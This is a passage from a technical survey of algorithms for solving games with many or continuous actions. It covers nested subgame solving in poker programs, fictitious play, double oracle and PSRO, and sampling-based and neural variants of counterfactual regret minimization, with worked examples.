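The humans won the match by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. Translation errors were only one weakness, but Ganzfried understood Polk to regard them as the biggest. A different translation formula would still have left gaps between the bet sizes. Some programs tried to correct the pot size by making an unusual bet that they would otherwise have avoided.

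### Solving the rest of the hand again

Nested subgame solving avoids translation by computing a new strategy for the bet the opponent actually made. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes it as a key component of Libratus. When the opponent bets an amount off the menu, the program builds and solves the part of the game tree that follows, during play and with the true pot and stacks. It joins the result to its precomputed strategy and does the same for the next bet off the menu.

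Hidden cards make this harder than in chess, because the right strategy for the rest of a hand cannot be worked out from the rest of the hand alone. Brown and Sandholm show why with a coin game. Only one player sees how the coin lands. That player can sell it for 0.5 if it is heads, or pay 0.5 to get rid of it if it is tails. If the player keeps it, the opponent guesses which side it landed on, and the loser pays the winner 1. The opponent should guess heads 25% of the time, because keeping the coin is then worth as much as selling it, whichever side it landed on. If the two selling prices are swapped, the opponent should guess heads 75% of the time, although the guessing game is the same.

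The program therefore adds an option to the subgame that lets the opponent, with each possible hand, either continue or take a fixed payoff equal to what that hand could have earned by other play. Solving the subgame with this option pushes the program towards a reply that makes the unfamiliar bet no better for the opponent than the familiar ones.

In the bluffing game with menu sizes of 0.5 and 1, the payment is 0 for a losing hand and 1.5 for a winning one. Against a bet of 0.75, the program must call at least 4/7 of the time to make bluffs unprofitable and at most 2/3 of the time to keep the winning hand from earning more than 1.5. The pseudo-harmonic answer, 4/7, is the low end of this range, so the two approaches agree on this call. Solving again helps in later decisions, which now use the correct pot.

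The payments have to be estimated from the small game, which can estimate values well even when its strategies are poor. In one shortened version of hold'em, Brown and Sandholm found that an abstraction with 0.02% of the full game's size gave a first-player strategy that a best response could beat by 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The second player wins only about 37 in the exact solution, and the abstraction estimated that value as 35. They also prove that, in games without private actions, errors of at most $\Delta$ in the payments add at most $2\Delta$ to the exploitability of the best strategy obtainable by changing only the subgames.

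A simpler approach leaves out the exit and assumes that the opponent has followed the precomputed strategy. It often works well but can fail badly. Brown and Sandholm tested both approaches on games with simplified cards. In one game, the simpler approach raised exploitability from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while their best method with payments lowered it to 9.

Nested solving did much better than the leading translation method when tested on bets left out of the precomputed strategy. The version that takes less computation starts the new subgame after the opponent's bet and needs estimated payoffs. The other version starts just before the bet and also recomputes the replies to all the other bets. If the opponent's first action of the hand was left out of the precomputed strategy, this second version has to solve the entire game again.

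DeepStack solves again at every decision, whether or not the opponent's bet was in a preset list of sizes. It stores only the probabilities of its own possible hands and a value for each of the opponent's possible hands, and it can update both without knowing what the opponent bet. Early in a hand, the remaining tree is too large to solve to the end, so DeepStack looks a few moves ahead and estimates the values beyond them. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* also uses limited look-ahead to answer unfamiliar bets from the start of the hand, without translation. In 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* described programs that rely on abstraction alone as mostly obsolete.

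### The menu inside the look-ahead

Re-solving adds only the bet the opponent has already made. The look-ahead still needs a set of sizes for later bets, and the choice of sizes affects the result. In a DeepStack experiment, using bets of 0.5, 1 and 2 pots beat using only a pot-sized bet by 96 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

*RL-CFR* (Li, Fang and Huang, 2024) trains a small neural network to choose this menu at each decision. The network receives public information, such as the shared cards, the chips and the earlier bets, and selects up to three raises, each at most 5 times the pot. Folding, calling and all-in are always available. During training, the program solves the same position twice, once with the network's menu and once with raises of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the pot. The difference in value is the network's reward. CFR still computes the mixed strategy, which ordinary reinforcement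 learning handles poorly.

They built this on their own replication of ReBeL, a program that combines reinforcement learning with repeated solving, and played the two versions against each other for 600,000 hands. The version with chosen menus won by 64 ± 11 thousandths of a big blind per hand, more than the 50 that professionals commonly aim for against weaker players.

| Program | Result against Slumbot |
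|---|---|
| RL-CFR | 84 ± 17 |
| ReBeL, replicated | 18 ± 16 |
| ReBeL, original | 45 ± 5 |

(Thousandths of a big blind won per hand. Slumbot won the 2018 computer poker competition.)

The replicated ReBeL is a weak baseline because it had less training than the original, but RL-CFR used the same value network, so the 66-point difference between them comes from the choice of bets. RL-CFR also beat a fixed menu of six raises by 23 points, in about two thirds of the running time. On more than 10,000 positions from the final betting round, its exploitability was 17, compared with 20 for the replicated ReBeL. This improvement is much smaller than one would expect from the win rates, and it is little evidence of how exploitable RL-CFR is earlier in the hand.

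Strong programs now usually use a short menu of possible future bets and compute a new solution for each bet the opponent makes. RL-CFR itself used nested solving against Slumbot. A 2026 program uses no menu and learns its bets as continuous actions.

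## Adding actions by best response

Most points on an even grid are actions that the equilibrium never uses. In the example game, the $y$-player needs only −1 and 1, and the $x$-player needs only 0.2. Other methods start with one or a few actions per player and add only best responses to the opponent's current mixture. Each step solves an optimization problem to find the action that earns the most against that mixture, without scoring the whole action set. When the mixture contains only a few actions, this problem may take a line of calculus, or it may be hard.

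### Fictitious play on an interval

Fictitious play needs little change to handle continuous actions, because the opponent's mixture is a uniform draw from the stored list of past actions. In *Fictitious play for continuous games*, Danskin (1954) proved that the average strategies still converge when the payoff is continuous and the action sets are compact. He modelled his proof on Robinson's for finite games. A sequel, *Fictitious play for continuous games revisited* (1981), extended the theorem to approximate best responses. In *Stochastic fictitious play with continuous action sets*, Perkins and Leslie (2014) studied the version in which players randomize their responses.

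Ganzfried (2020), in *Algorithm for Computing Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Continuous Games*, applied the method to a Blotto game, in which two players divide forces over battlefields. The three battlefields are worth 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, in one of three equally likely orders. The first player has 10 units of force but does not know the order. The second has 7 units and knows it. Whoever commits more to a battlefield wins its value from the other player.

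The payoff jumps when one side's force overtakes the other's, so calculus does not help find a best response. Ganzfried uses an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The first player's program has a yes-or-no variable for each combination of past opponent action, order and position, which records whether the new allocation wins there. That adds nine variables per round, or 45,000 by round 5,000.

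Those 5,000 rounds took 6.9 hours on a laptop. At the end, neither player could gain more than 0.031 by deviating, in a game with payoffs between −1 and 1. The first player lost about 0.11 on average, so knowing the order was worth more than the extra force. The gain from deviating first fell below 0.05 after 29 minutes, and 5,000 further rounds lowered it only to 0.021. Progress slows because each new action changes the average less and each integer program is larger than the last. Ganzfried suggests responding to a random sample of past actions instead, which would keep the programs small but add noise.

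Ganzfried also writes that the convergence theorem for finite games does not extend to continuous games. Danskin's theorem does extend it to continuous games with continuous payoffs, but does not cover this game, because Blotto payoffs are discontinuous.

Fictitious play is slow partly because it gives the newest best response a weight of $1/(t+1)$ after $t$ rounds, whether or not that helps. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* instead picks the weight that minimizes exploitability, in games with finitely many actions. The search needs a positive minimum weight, because otherwise it can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the best weight on paper is 2/3. Paper and scissors are then equally good replies, and if the algorithm picks paper again, any further weight on it raises exploitability. With the minimum weight, exploitability after $T$ rounds is of order $1/T$,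 with a constant that depends on the game.

### Double oracle

Double oracle goes further and recomputes the weights of all the listed actions in every round. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced it for finite games in 2003, and Adam and colleagues extended it to continuous ones. An oracle here is a routine that returns a best response, and there is one for each player. Each round has three steps:

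1. Solve the small game in which both players may use only the actions on their lists. A linear program does this and returns mixed strategies $p_i$ and $q_i$.
2. Find a best response to $q_i$ and one to $p_i$ over the full action sets.
3. Stop if neither player gains enough from these responses. Otherwise add them to the lists and repeat.

The best responses also bound the value $v$ of the full game. The first player can guarantee whatever $p_i$ earns against its worst-case opponent, and the second can hold the first to whatever the best reply to $q_i$ earns:

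$$\min_y u(p_i,y)\;\le\; v\;\le\;\max_x u(x,q_i).$$

The gap between the bounds is exactly the exploitability of $(p_i,q_i)$, so the program knows how good its answer is without any extra computation.

Here is the whole method on the example game, starting from $x=0$ and $y=0$.

| Round | $x$-player's mixture | $y$-player's mixture | Actions added | Bounds on the value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
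| 1 | 0 | 0 | $y=1$ | −1, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | $x=0.75$ | −1, 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0 (5/9), 0.75 (4/9) | 0 (1/2), 1 (1/2) | $x=0.375$, $y=-1$ | −1.833, −0.219 | 1.615 |
| 4 | 0 (47%), 0.375 (53%) | −1 (22.5%), 1 (77.5%) | $x=0.1875$ | −0.550, −0.480 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.1875 (93%), 0.375 (7%) | −1 (19%), 1 (81%) | $x=0.28125$ | −0.484, −0.467 | 0.018 |

The gap grows before it shrinks. In round 3 the $x$-player mixes 0 and 0.75, which is optimal against an opponent who can only choose 0 or 1. The $y$-player's best response in the full game is −1, which is not yet on the list and pushes the payoff down to −1.833. A program can avoid reporting this setback by keeping each player's best strategy so far, since each player's bound is valid on its own. After round 3, the $x$-player's earlier choice of 0 guarantees −1 and the $y$-player's new mixture guarantees −0.219, so that pair has a gap of 0.781.

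From round 4 onwards, each round halves the interval around 0.2. The $x$-player mixes the two listed actions on either side of 0.2, and the $y$-player's mixture puts the peak of the payoff curve midway between them, so the $x$-player's best response is the midpoint. With neighbours $h$ apart the gap is $h^2/2$, as on a grid, so every round divides it by four. By round 8 the gap is 0.0003, with seven actions on the $x$-player's list and three on the $y$-player's. An even grid with the same local spacing needs 86 points per player. Fictitious play from the same start has an exploitability of 0.92 after five rounds.

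### Why it converges

Adam and colleagues prove that if the payoff is continuous and the action sets are compact, double oracle stops after finitely many rounds with an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for any $\varepsilon>0$. With $\varepsilon=0$ it may never stop, but the strategies then have a convergent subsequence, and every such subsequence converges to an equilibrium.

The proof takes a convergent subsequence with limits $p^*$ and $q^*$ and shows that no $y$ beats $q^*$ against $p^*$. If $y$ was ever added to the list, it cannot beat $q_i$ in any later small game, so by continuity it cannot beat $q^*$ against $p^*$. If $y$ was never added, the best response added in each round did at least as well as $y$. Because the action set is compact, a subsequence of those best responses converges to some point. That point is a limit of listed actions, so it cannot beat $q^*$, and therefore neither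 can $y$. The same argument works for the other player.

The strategies need not converge. Suppose the $x$-player's action set consists of two copies of the same interval with identical payoffs. The best-response routine may then alternate between the copies forever, even though the gap goes to zero.

Adam and colleagues leave the speed of convergence as an open problem, but a similar argument gives a crude limit on the number of rounds when payoffs have bounded slopes. If a best response gains more than $\varepsilon$ and payoffs change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the new action must be more than $\varepsilon/L$ away from every action already on the list. An interval can hold only a limited number of points that far apart, so the number of such rounds is limited too. In the example game, with slopes of up to 11 and 10, the gap must fall to 0.02 within about 4,200 rounds, though the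 actual run needed only five. In $d$ dimensions the limit grows as $(L/\varepsilon)^d$, like the size of a grid, so double oracle has no better guarantee than a grid for arbitrary payoffs of this kind. Its advantage is that many games need far fewer actions than this limit.

### Experiments on small games and Blotto

Adam and colleagues compared double oracle with fictitious play on the example game and on a wavier payoff, $-\cos^2((x-0.1)y)-x\sin(3x+y)$. Double oracle converged much faster on both. On the wavier payoff, it gave the $x$-player a mixture of four points, whereas fictitious play spread the probability over a range with peaks at those points. They found best responses by checking an evenly spaced grid, so the computed bounds are only as accurate as that grid.

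In a Blotto game with a continuous payoff, each player divides one unit of force among the battlefields, and the payoff on each battlefield rises linearly from −1 to 1 as the player's lead goes from $-c$ to $c$. An integer program finds the best response, using two binary variables per battlefield for each action in the opponent's mixture. With ten battlefields and $c=1/16$, there are about two million allocations in multiples of $c$, so the full payoff table would have about four trillion entries. Double oracle needs only the entries for the actions it adds to each player's list.

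With three battlefields and $c=1/32$, double oracle converged much faster when it started from the three allocations that put everything on one battlefield than when it started at random. The best response to a single allocation adds $c$ on two battlefields, just enough to win them outright, and takes $2c$ from the third. If the allocation is made of multiples of $c$, so is the response. A run that starts on these multiples, unlike one that starts at random, can therefore stay on them, and an equilibrium exists there. The value of $c$ seemed to affect the speed more than the number of battlefields did. Adam and colleagues say that double oracle also beats fictitious play on Blotto, but their detailed results for that game cover only double oracle.

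### More than two players

*Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (Kroupa and Votroubek, 2021) proves convergence for any number of players and for payoffs that do not sum to zero. The steps are the same, except that the algorithm needs an equilibrium of a small general-sum game, which a linear program cannot find in general. No efficient method is known for finding one, even approximately, so this step can become the bottleneck as the lists of actions grow. There is also no common value to bound, so instead of using a single gap, the algorithm stops when no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching actions.

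The method found a true equilibrium of the cubic game of Stein and colleagues in at most 0.2 seconds. The first player plays 0.11 with probability 44% and −1 with probability 56%, and the second plays 0.72. STON'R stopped at a local equilibrium of the same game, where the second player could gain 2.24 by switching actions. In 100 random five-player games with quartic polynomial payoffs between pairs of players, the method reached $\varepsilon=0.01$ after five rounds and 0.8 seconds on average.

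In one three-player game, a player ended up mixing the actions 0.35 and 0.36. That player's payoff is concave in their own action, so the exact answer is a single action. The mixture is left over from the search for it, as in the last rounds of the example game.

Adding actions by best response saves little work in some games. On random network games with 20 actions per player, the method took almost 18 rounds on average, by which time a player may have added nearly every action.

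### Best responses trained by reinforcement learning

In a large game played in turns, an "action" on the list is a policy for the whole game, and no formula or integer program finds the best one. Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in 2017. In each round, PSRO trains a neural network by reinforcement learning to beat the opponent's current mixture of networks, which stays fixed during training. It then plays the new network against every network on the other side's list to estimate their payoffs, and solves the resulting payoff table. To use a mixture, a player draws one network at the start of a game and follows it to the end.

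The method does not specify which mixture the new network should train against. Using an equilibrium of the table gives double oracle, using a uniform mixture of all past networks gives fictitious play, and using only the latest network gives simple best-response dynamics, which usually fail in zero-sum games.

| | Stored after $t$ rounds | Work in round $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | $t$ actions per player | two best responses to mixtures of $t$ actions |
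| Double oracle | up to $t$ actions per player and their payoffs | two best responses and a linear program |
| PSRO | $t$ networks per player and estimated payoffs | two training runs, $2t-1$ new pairings to simulate and a linear program |

In a two-player game, fifty rounds of PSRO take about 100 training runs and 2,500 pairings. At 1,000 games per pairing, that is 2.5 million games. Even then, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, each entry of the payoff table has a standard error of up to 0.016. The training runs usually take most of the compute, because each one may need millions of games. With $n$ players, the table has $t^n$ entries after $t$ rounds, so filling it can take more compute than training.

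Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, note that variants of the method have worked on Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, and on the video game StarCraft. They write that, in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds are enough for strong play even in games far too large to enumerate.

### Games that defeat it

Zhang and Sandholm then use a simple game to show how badly the method can do. Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one, and equal numbers tie. The only equilibrium is for both to pick $n-1$.

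If both players start at 0, the best response is 1, because it wins 2 while any larger number wins only 1. With 0 and 1 on the lists, both players choose 1, and the best response is 2. Double oracle continues adding one number at a time, and the exploitability stays at 4 until the last step, when it drops to zero. Stopping early therefore leaves the players as exploitable as they were at the start.

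The players can write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. The game then needs only a few states per digit to track who is ahead and whether the difference could still be exactly one. With 20 digits there are about a million numbers. If both players start from random numbers, the larger is on average two thirds of the way up, so double oracle still needs at least about 350,000 rounds on average.

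The number of rounds grows linearly with the number of actions $N$, while Hazan and Koren's lower bound for all best-response methods grows only as $\sqrt N$. The payoffs also form a long staircase, and the bound for Assos and colleagues' variant depends on the length of such staircases.

Some of the lower bounds are weaker because they assume that, when equilibria or best responses are tied, the program always picks the one that leads to the most rounds. Each row of the table describes a family of games in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game.

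| Game | Actions in the smallest equilibrium | Starting policies | Ties between equilibria of the small game | Ties between best responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, hidden information | 1 | random | none | none |
| Zero-sum, both players see the state | 1 | random | none | worst case |
| General-sum tree, hidden information | 1 | worst case | worst case | no assumption |
| Zero-sum tree, both players see the state | 2 | worst case | worst case | worst case |

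The second family drops the 2-point bonus, so every larger number is an equally good reply to 0. A program that picked among them at random would climb much faster.

Only the last row covers zero-sum trees such as poker, and its bound requires every choice to go wrong. The construction also has the program keep adding best responses that earn nothing extra, so the bound no longer applies if the program adds an action only when it gains at least some fixed amount. For trees, some versions of double oracle also take at most a polynomial number of rounds in the size of the tree.

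Zhang and Sandholm's games are finite, but a continuous payoff can cause the same climb. Let both players choose from $[0,1]$, and let the payoff depend only on the difference between their choices. The player with the larger number earns an amount that rises to 1 at a difference of 0.001, falls to 1/2 at 0.002 and stays at 1/2 for larger differences. Starting from 0, each best response is 0.001 above the last, so double oracle needs 1,000 rounds to reach the equilibrium at 1. This is possible because the payoff has slopes of 1,000. If the payoff changes more gradually, a best response must be far from the listed actions to gain much.

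### Equilibria that no finite list contains

Some continuous games have only equilibria with infinite support, so double oracle can approach them but never finish. Glicksberg and Gross studied the payoff

$$u(x,y)=\frac{(1+x)(1+y)(1-xy)}{(1+xy)^2},\qquad x,y\in[0,1].$$

In equilibrium both players use the distribution that puts probability $\tfrac4\pi\arctan\sqrt z$ on the numbers up to $z$. Against it, every action gives a payoff of exactly $4/\pi$, or about 1.273.

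No finite mixture can replace this distribution. Since it covers the whole interval, any equilibrium strategy of the $y$-player must make the payoff constant in $x$. Each nonzero action $y$ in a finite mixture contributes a term that blows up at $x=-1/y$, where its denominator $(1+xy)^2$ is zero. These points differ between actions, so the terms cannot cancel. The action $y=0$ contributes $1+x$, which is not constant.

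Double oracle still makes quick progress. Starting from $x=0$ and $y=0$, the gaps in the first four rounds are 1, 2, 0.114 and 0.049. By the fourth round the value is known to lie between 1.235 and 1.284, and neither player has more than three actions. An infinite support is therefore not a serious problem when the payoff is smooth and a moderate error is acceptable, but the action lists must keep growing as the target error shrinks.

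A very large finite support has a similar effect. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's games, one player writes a string of $k$ binary digits and the other tries to guess it. An exact equilibrium uses all $2^k$ strings, so double oracle takes exponentially many rounds to find one. But after $2t$ rounds, both players have the same $t$ strings, and neither can gain more than about $1/t$ by deviating.

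### When the best response is not the best

All these guarantees assume that the oracle finds the best action in the full set. If every action it returns has a payoff within $\delta$ of the best, the true gap exceeds the reported one by at most $2\delta$, which is often tolerable. But an optimizer that finds only a local optimum gives no bound on $\delta$.

In the example game, suppose the $y$-player's oracle is a gradient search that always starts from $y=1$. Against any mixture with an average $x$ below 1, a small move away from $y=1$ makes the $y$-player worse off, so the search always returns 1 and never finds −1. With only 0 and 1 on the $y$-player's list, the $x$-player's strategy approaches $x=1/3$ and the $y$-player's approaches playing $y=1$ with probability 4/9. The program then reports a value of about −0.222 and a gap close to zero. In the full game, $y=-1$ lowers the payoff to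 −1.556, so the true exploitability is 1.333.

Running the search from several starting points would solve this case, since any start far enough to the left leads to −1. There is no easy remedy in many dimensions. Kroupa and Votroubek use global polynomial solvers where they can and a local solver elsewhere. They report that the local solver did well enough, but their theorem does not cover those runs. PSRO has the same weakness, because a network that has not learned to exploit the current mixture makes that mixture look safer than it is.

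### Moving the actions instead of adding more

*Incremental Multiple Oracle* (Martin and Sandholm, 2026) does without an exact oracle. The method, which first appeared as *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (2024), keeps a fixed number of actions per player and changes both their positions and their weights. Each iteration computes the payoffs between the current actions and shifts the weights slightly to reduce exploitability in the game restricted to those actions. It then moves the actions that are best responses in this restricted game slightly in the direction that increases their payoff in the full game.

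Memory use stays constant, and no step requires fully solving a game or an optimization problem, but the method needs many more iterations. With 100 actions per player, 100,000 iterations require computing a billion payoffs.

In the example game, one point for the $x$-player and two for the $y$-player are enough. If the $x$-player's point is near 0.2 and the $y$-player's points are at −0.5 and 0.5, the payoff is $-0.08-0.4y^2$, so these two points move outwards to −1 and 1. Their weights then have to reach 0.78 and 0.22.

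Martin and Sandholm tested the method on seven games, including Glicksberg and Gross's game, a Blotto game and two kinds of auction. In Blotto and one of the auctions, they replaced the abrupt rule for who wins with a smooth one, which gives the points a slope to follow. Exploitability became low in all seven games when each player had enough points. The user has to choose the number of points in advance, and too few leave an error that further training can't remove.

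There is no proof of convergence, and the points can get stuck. If both of the $y$-player's points start close to 1 and the $x$-player's starts close to 0.75, all three end at the local equilibrium $(0.75,1)$, whose exploitability is 5.5. Double oracle with an exact oracle would add the action −1 in the next round. Martin and Sandholm measure exploitability by searching a fine grid of actions, which would reveal this failure in one or two dimensions but takes too much computation in many dimensions.

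## Sampling actions and estimating regrets

Double oracle keeps its lists of actions short by adding actions one at a time. CFR can instead keep the full list and do less work for each action. It can visit only some of the actions in each iteration, or predict an action's regret from the regrets of similar actions instead of storing it.

### Monte Carlo CFR

Ordinary CFR walks through the whole game tree in every iteration. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues introduced Monte Carlo CFR, which walks through only a random part of the tree, in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*. To correct for the parts it skips, the program divides the payoff at each outcome it reaches by $q$, the probability that an iteration reaches that outcome. An outcome reached in one iteration out of 50 therefore counts 50 times as much in that iteration, which makes the estimated regrets correct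 on average.

External sampling updates one player at a time. It tries all of that player's actions, but at each of the opponent's decisions it samples one action from their current strategy, and it samples one result for each chance event. CFR weights every outcome by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to it. External sampling reaches the outcome with that same probability, so dividing by the sampling probability to keep the estimate unbiased cancels the weight.

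Outcome sampling plays the game once from start to finish and updates only the information sets it visits. It therefore samples the player's own actions too, with enough exploration that every action has some chance of being chosen.

A game tree with two decisions of 100 actions each has 10,000 outcomes. The table shows how many of them each method reaches to update one player's regrets once.

| Method | Each player makes one decision | One player makes both |
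|---|---|---|
| CFR | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| External sampling | 100 | 10,000 |
| Outcome sampling | 1 | 1 |

External sampling still explores every action at the player's own decisions, so if the same player made five decisions with 100 actions each, every iteration would reach 10 billion outcomes.

Outcome sampling is fast, but it has to multiply sampled payoffs by large weights. Suppose one player makes two decisions in a row, each with 100 actions, and the program samples uniformly. It reaches each outcome with probability $1/100\times1/100$, so it multiplies the payoff by 10,000 when it updates the second decision. The player's own probability of reaching that decision does not reduce the weight, because CFR computes an information set's value as if the player had been trying to reach it. With $d$ decisions of $U$ actions each, the weight at the last decision is $U^d$.

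Suppose the current strategy is uniform and all 100 actions at the second decision pay 1, so their true regrets are zero. When the program first reaches this decision, it estimates a payoff of 10,000 for the action it tried and 0 for the others. The strategy's estimated payoff is 100, so the estimated regret is 9,900 for the tried action and −100 for each of the others. Regret matching then plays the tried action every time until further samples correct the mistake.

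The estimate for any one action is 10,000 with probability 1/10,000 and otherwise 0. It has the correct average, 1, but its standard deviation is about 100. Averaging this noise down to 0.01 takes about 100 million iterations, whereas one full pass over the 10,000 outcomes gives the exact answer. The regret bound of Lanctot and his co-authors also contains the factor $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest probability of reaching any outcome. Here the factor is 10,000, so the same guarantee takes 100 million times as many iterations.

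Sampling the player's preferred actions more often reduces the noise in the estimates that matter most. Lanctot and colleagues chose an action uniformly 60% of the time and followed the current strategy otherwise. Suppose there are two decisions with 100 actions each, and the strategy always picks the same action at each decision. The outcome of those two actions has weight $1/0.406^2$, or about 6. An outcome that requires two actions the strategy never picks has weight $1/0.006^2$, or about 28,000.

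Experiments on four games with 22 to 98 million positions compared CFR with external sampling and outcome sampling. In Goofspiel, a card game of secret bids, one iteration took 110 seconds with CFR, 0.15 seconds with external sampling and 0.00015 seconds with outcome sampling. Both sampling methods brought exploitability below 0.5 after visiting a few million positions, while CFR needed 2.5 billion. Outcome sampling was the best method in Goofspiel but did worse than CFR in a version of tic-tac-toe with delayed information about the opponent's moves. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, Monte Carlo CFR later produced the main precomputed strategies of Libratus and of Pluribus, a six-player poker program.

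Another way to reduce the noise is to subtract a predicted payoff, or baseline, from the actual payoff, multiply the difference by the weight, and then add the prediction back. Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, showed how to do this for any sampling scheme. A poor baseline leaves most of the noise, but in the example where every action has a payoff of 1, a baseline of 1 makes all the estimates exact.

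### Trying some of the player's own actions

In 2012, Gibson, Burch and colleagues, in *Efficient Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Games with Many Player Actions*, proposed a compromise between trying one action and trying all of them. Their method, average-strategy sampling, draws single actions for chance and the opponent. At the player's own decisions, it tries each action $a$ independently with probability

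$$\rho(a)=\max\left\{\varepsilon,\ \frac{\beta+\tau s(a)}{\beta+\sum_b s(b)}\right\},$$

or with certainty if this exceeds 1. Here $s(a)$ is the total weight of $a$ in the player's average strategy so far. The constant $\beta$ makes the program explore more at the start, when the average strategy is still unreliable. Gibson and his co-authors used $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\tau=1000$ and $\beta=10^6$. Once the effect of $\beta$ has faded, the program always tries an action that the average strategy uses at least 0.1% of the time, and tries each of the others with probability at least 5%.

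Suppose one player makes both decisions in the tree above, and the average strategy uses three of the 100 actions at each. An iteration then samples about $3+97\times0.05=7.85$ actions per decision and reaches about 62 outcomes instead of 10,000. The largest weight is $20\times20=400$, compared with 10,000 for uniform outcome sampling.

The method relies on the fact that a player's regret over the whole game is a weighted sum of the local regrets. The weight of each information set is the probability that a best response to the opponent's average strategy would lead there, so information sets that the best response avoids do not contribute. The program does not know the best response, but in a two-player zero-sum game the player's own average strategy approaches a best response.

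The main test was a shortened no-limit hold'em with two betting rounds, in which players could raise by any whole number of chips and the program grouped card deals into five classes. With 36 chips per player, the game had about 68 million information sets, and average-strategy sampling improved on external sampling's exploitability by 54%. The two methods hardly differed with 20 or 22 chips, and the advantage mostly grew as the stacks got larger. Outcome sampling did much worse than the others. All these figures measure exploitability within the game with grouped cards.

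Gibson and colleagues also corrected an error in the 2009 analysis, which had concluded that external sampling needs only a constant factor more iterations than CFR. The corrected factor is still constant if every sequence of the player's own actions leads to the same number of information sets, but it can be larger otherwise.

### Skipping actions that have done badly

Regret matching never plays an action with negative regret, so a program can stop visiting the action while its regret is certain to stay negative. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and an action's total regret is −500, the regret will take at least 500 rounds to become positive. The program can skip the action for those rounds and then update its regret in one pass, using the opponent's average strategy over that period.

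*Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (Brown and Sandholm, 2016) extends this idea to save memory as well. When the program prunes an action, it deletes all the regrets stored in the branch behind it. To restore the branch, it doesn't need the old regrets. It computes a best response there to the opponent's average strategy over all rounds so far, and sets the regrets as if the player had used that response from the beginning.

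An action that is not part of a best response to any equilibrium eventually needs very few visits. Suppose it earns 0.1 less per round than the player does. After $T$ rounds its regret is about $-0.1T$, so the program can skip it for the next $0.1T$ rounds. $T$ grows by about 10% between visits, so the number of visits grows as $\ln T$. Going from a thousand rounds to a million takes about 73 visits.

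In a version of Leduc hold'em with five bet sizes, pruning reduced memory use by a factor of 7 for CFR and 10 for CFR+. The full tree must still fit in memory during the early iterations, unless the program starts from the solution of a smaller game. Some games also have few bad actions to prune.

Pruning removes the useless parts of an interval but not the many actions in a fine grid that are only slightly worse than the best one. Against the $y$-player's equilibrium strategy in the example game, $x=0.21$ earns only 0.0002 less per round than $x=0.2$, so after a million rounds its regret is about −200. Regret can rise by up to 14 per round, the full range of payoffs, so the program can skip $x=0.21$ for only 14 rounds. It can skip $x=-1$, which earns 2.88 less than $x=0.2$, for about 200,000 rounds.

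### Predicting regret from features

Nearly identical actions are easier to handle if the program uses what it learns about one for the others. *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (Waugh, Morrill and colleagues, 2015) describes each information set and action by numerical features, such as the size of the pot and the ratio of the bet to the pot. Its method, regression CFR, trains one model to predict regrets from these features and applies regret matching to the predictions. Bets of 100 and 101 dollars have nearly the same features, so trying either improves the prediction for both.

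Payoffs in the example game are quadratic in $x$, so after trying any three actions, a regression on $x$ and $x^2$ exactly predicts the regrets of all actions in the interval. Grouping similar actions or hands is also a form of regression, one that predicts the same value for everything in a group.

For payoffs without such a simple shape, predictions contain errors. Let $\epsilon$ bound the error in the average regrets at one decision, measured as the Euclidean distance between the predicted and the true values for all $N$ actions. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the proof in the appendix bounds the average regret after $T$ rounds by

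$$\sqrt{\frac NT+2\sqrt N\,\epsilon}.$$

The first term is the usual bound for regret matching and vanishes with more rounds. The second shrinks only if the predictions improve. With 100 actions and $\epsilon=0.001$, the bound never falls below 0.14, and reducing it to 0.01 requires $\epsilon$ below 0.000005. In a game tree, the bound also grows with the number of information sets.

In *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games*, D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues (2020) tightened this analysis, removed the factor $\sqrt N$ in front of the error (measured as a sum of absolute differences), and extended the analysis to Hedge. In their experiments on Leduc hold'em and Goofspiel, regret matching did better when prediction errors were small, while Hedge could do better when they were large.

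Waugh and his co-authors tested their method on Leduc hold'em with eight features and regression trees of several sizes. Exploitability fell as fast as with CFR, then levelled off, at a higher level for smaller trees. A tree about two thirds the size of a full strategy gave a strategy 16 times less exploitable than a hand-made card abstraction of similar size. Larger trees appeared to be consistently better, whereas the finer abstractions described earlier were not always better. The game allowed only folding, calling and a fixed bet, so the experiment did not test whether sharing regret estimates across many bet sizes helps. The program also visited the whole game tree in every iteration instead of sampling actions.

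### Deep CFR

Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, combined regret prediction with external sampling. Their method, Deep CFR, repeats the following steps for each player in turn:

1. Walk through the tree many times with external sampling, and at each information set apply regret matching to the output of a neural network.
2. Store the sampled regrets in a large memory. When the memory is full, random replacement gives every sample so far the same chance of being in it.
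3. Train a new network from scratch to predict the average of the stored regrets.

At the end of training, Deep CFR fits a second network to the average strategy, using stored samples of past strategies. If no action has a positive predicted regret, Deep CFR plays the action with the highest predicted regret instead of a random one, which made it less sensitive to prediction errors.

Brown and colleagues used a network with 98,948 parameters for a shortened version of limit hold'em with over a billion information sets. They report that Deep CFR outperformed neural fictitious self-play, the previous leading neural method, and was competitive with abstractions designed for poker. Like regression CFR, Deep CFR has a bound on average regret that grows as the square root of the network's error.

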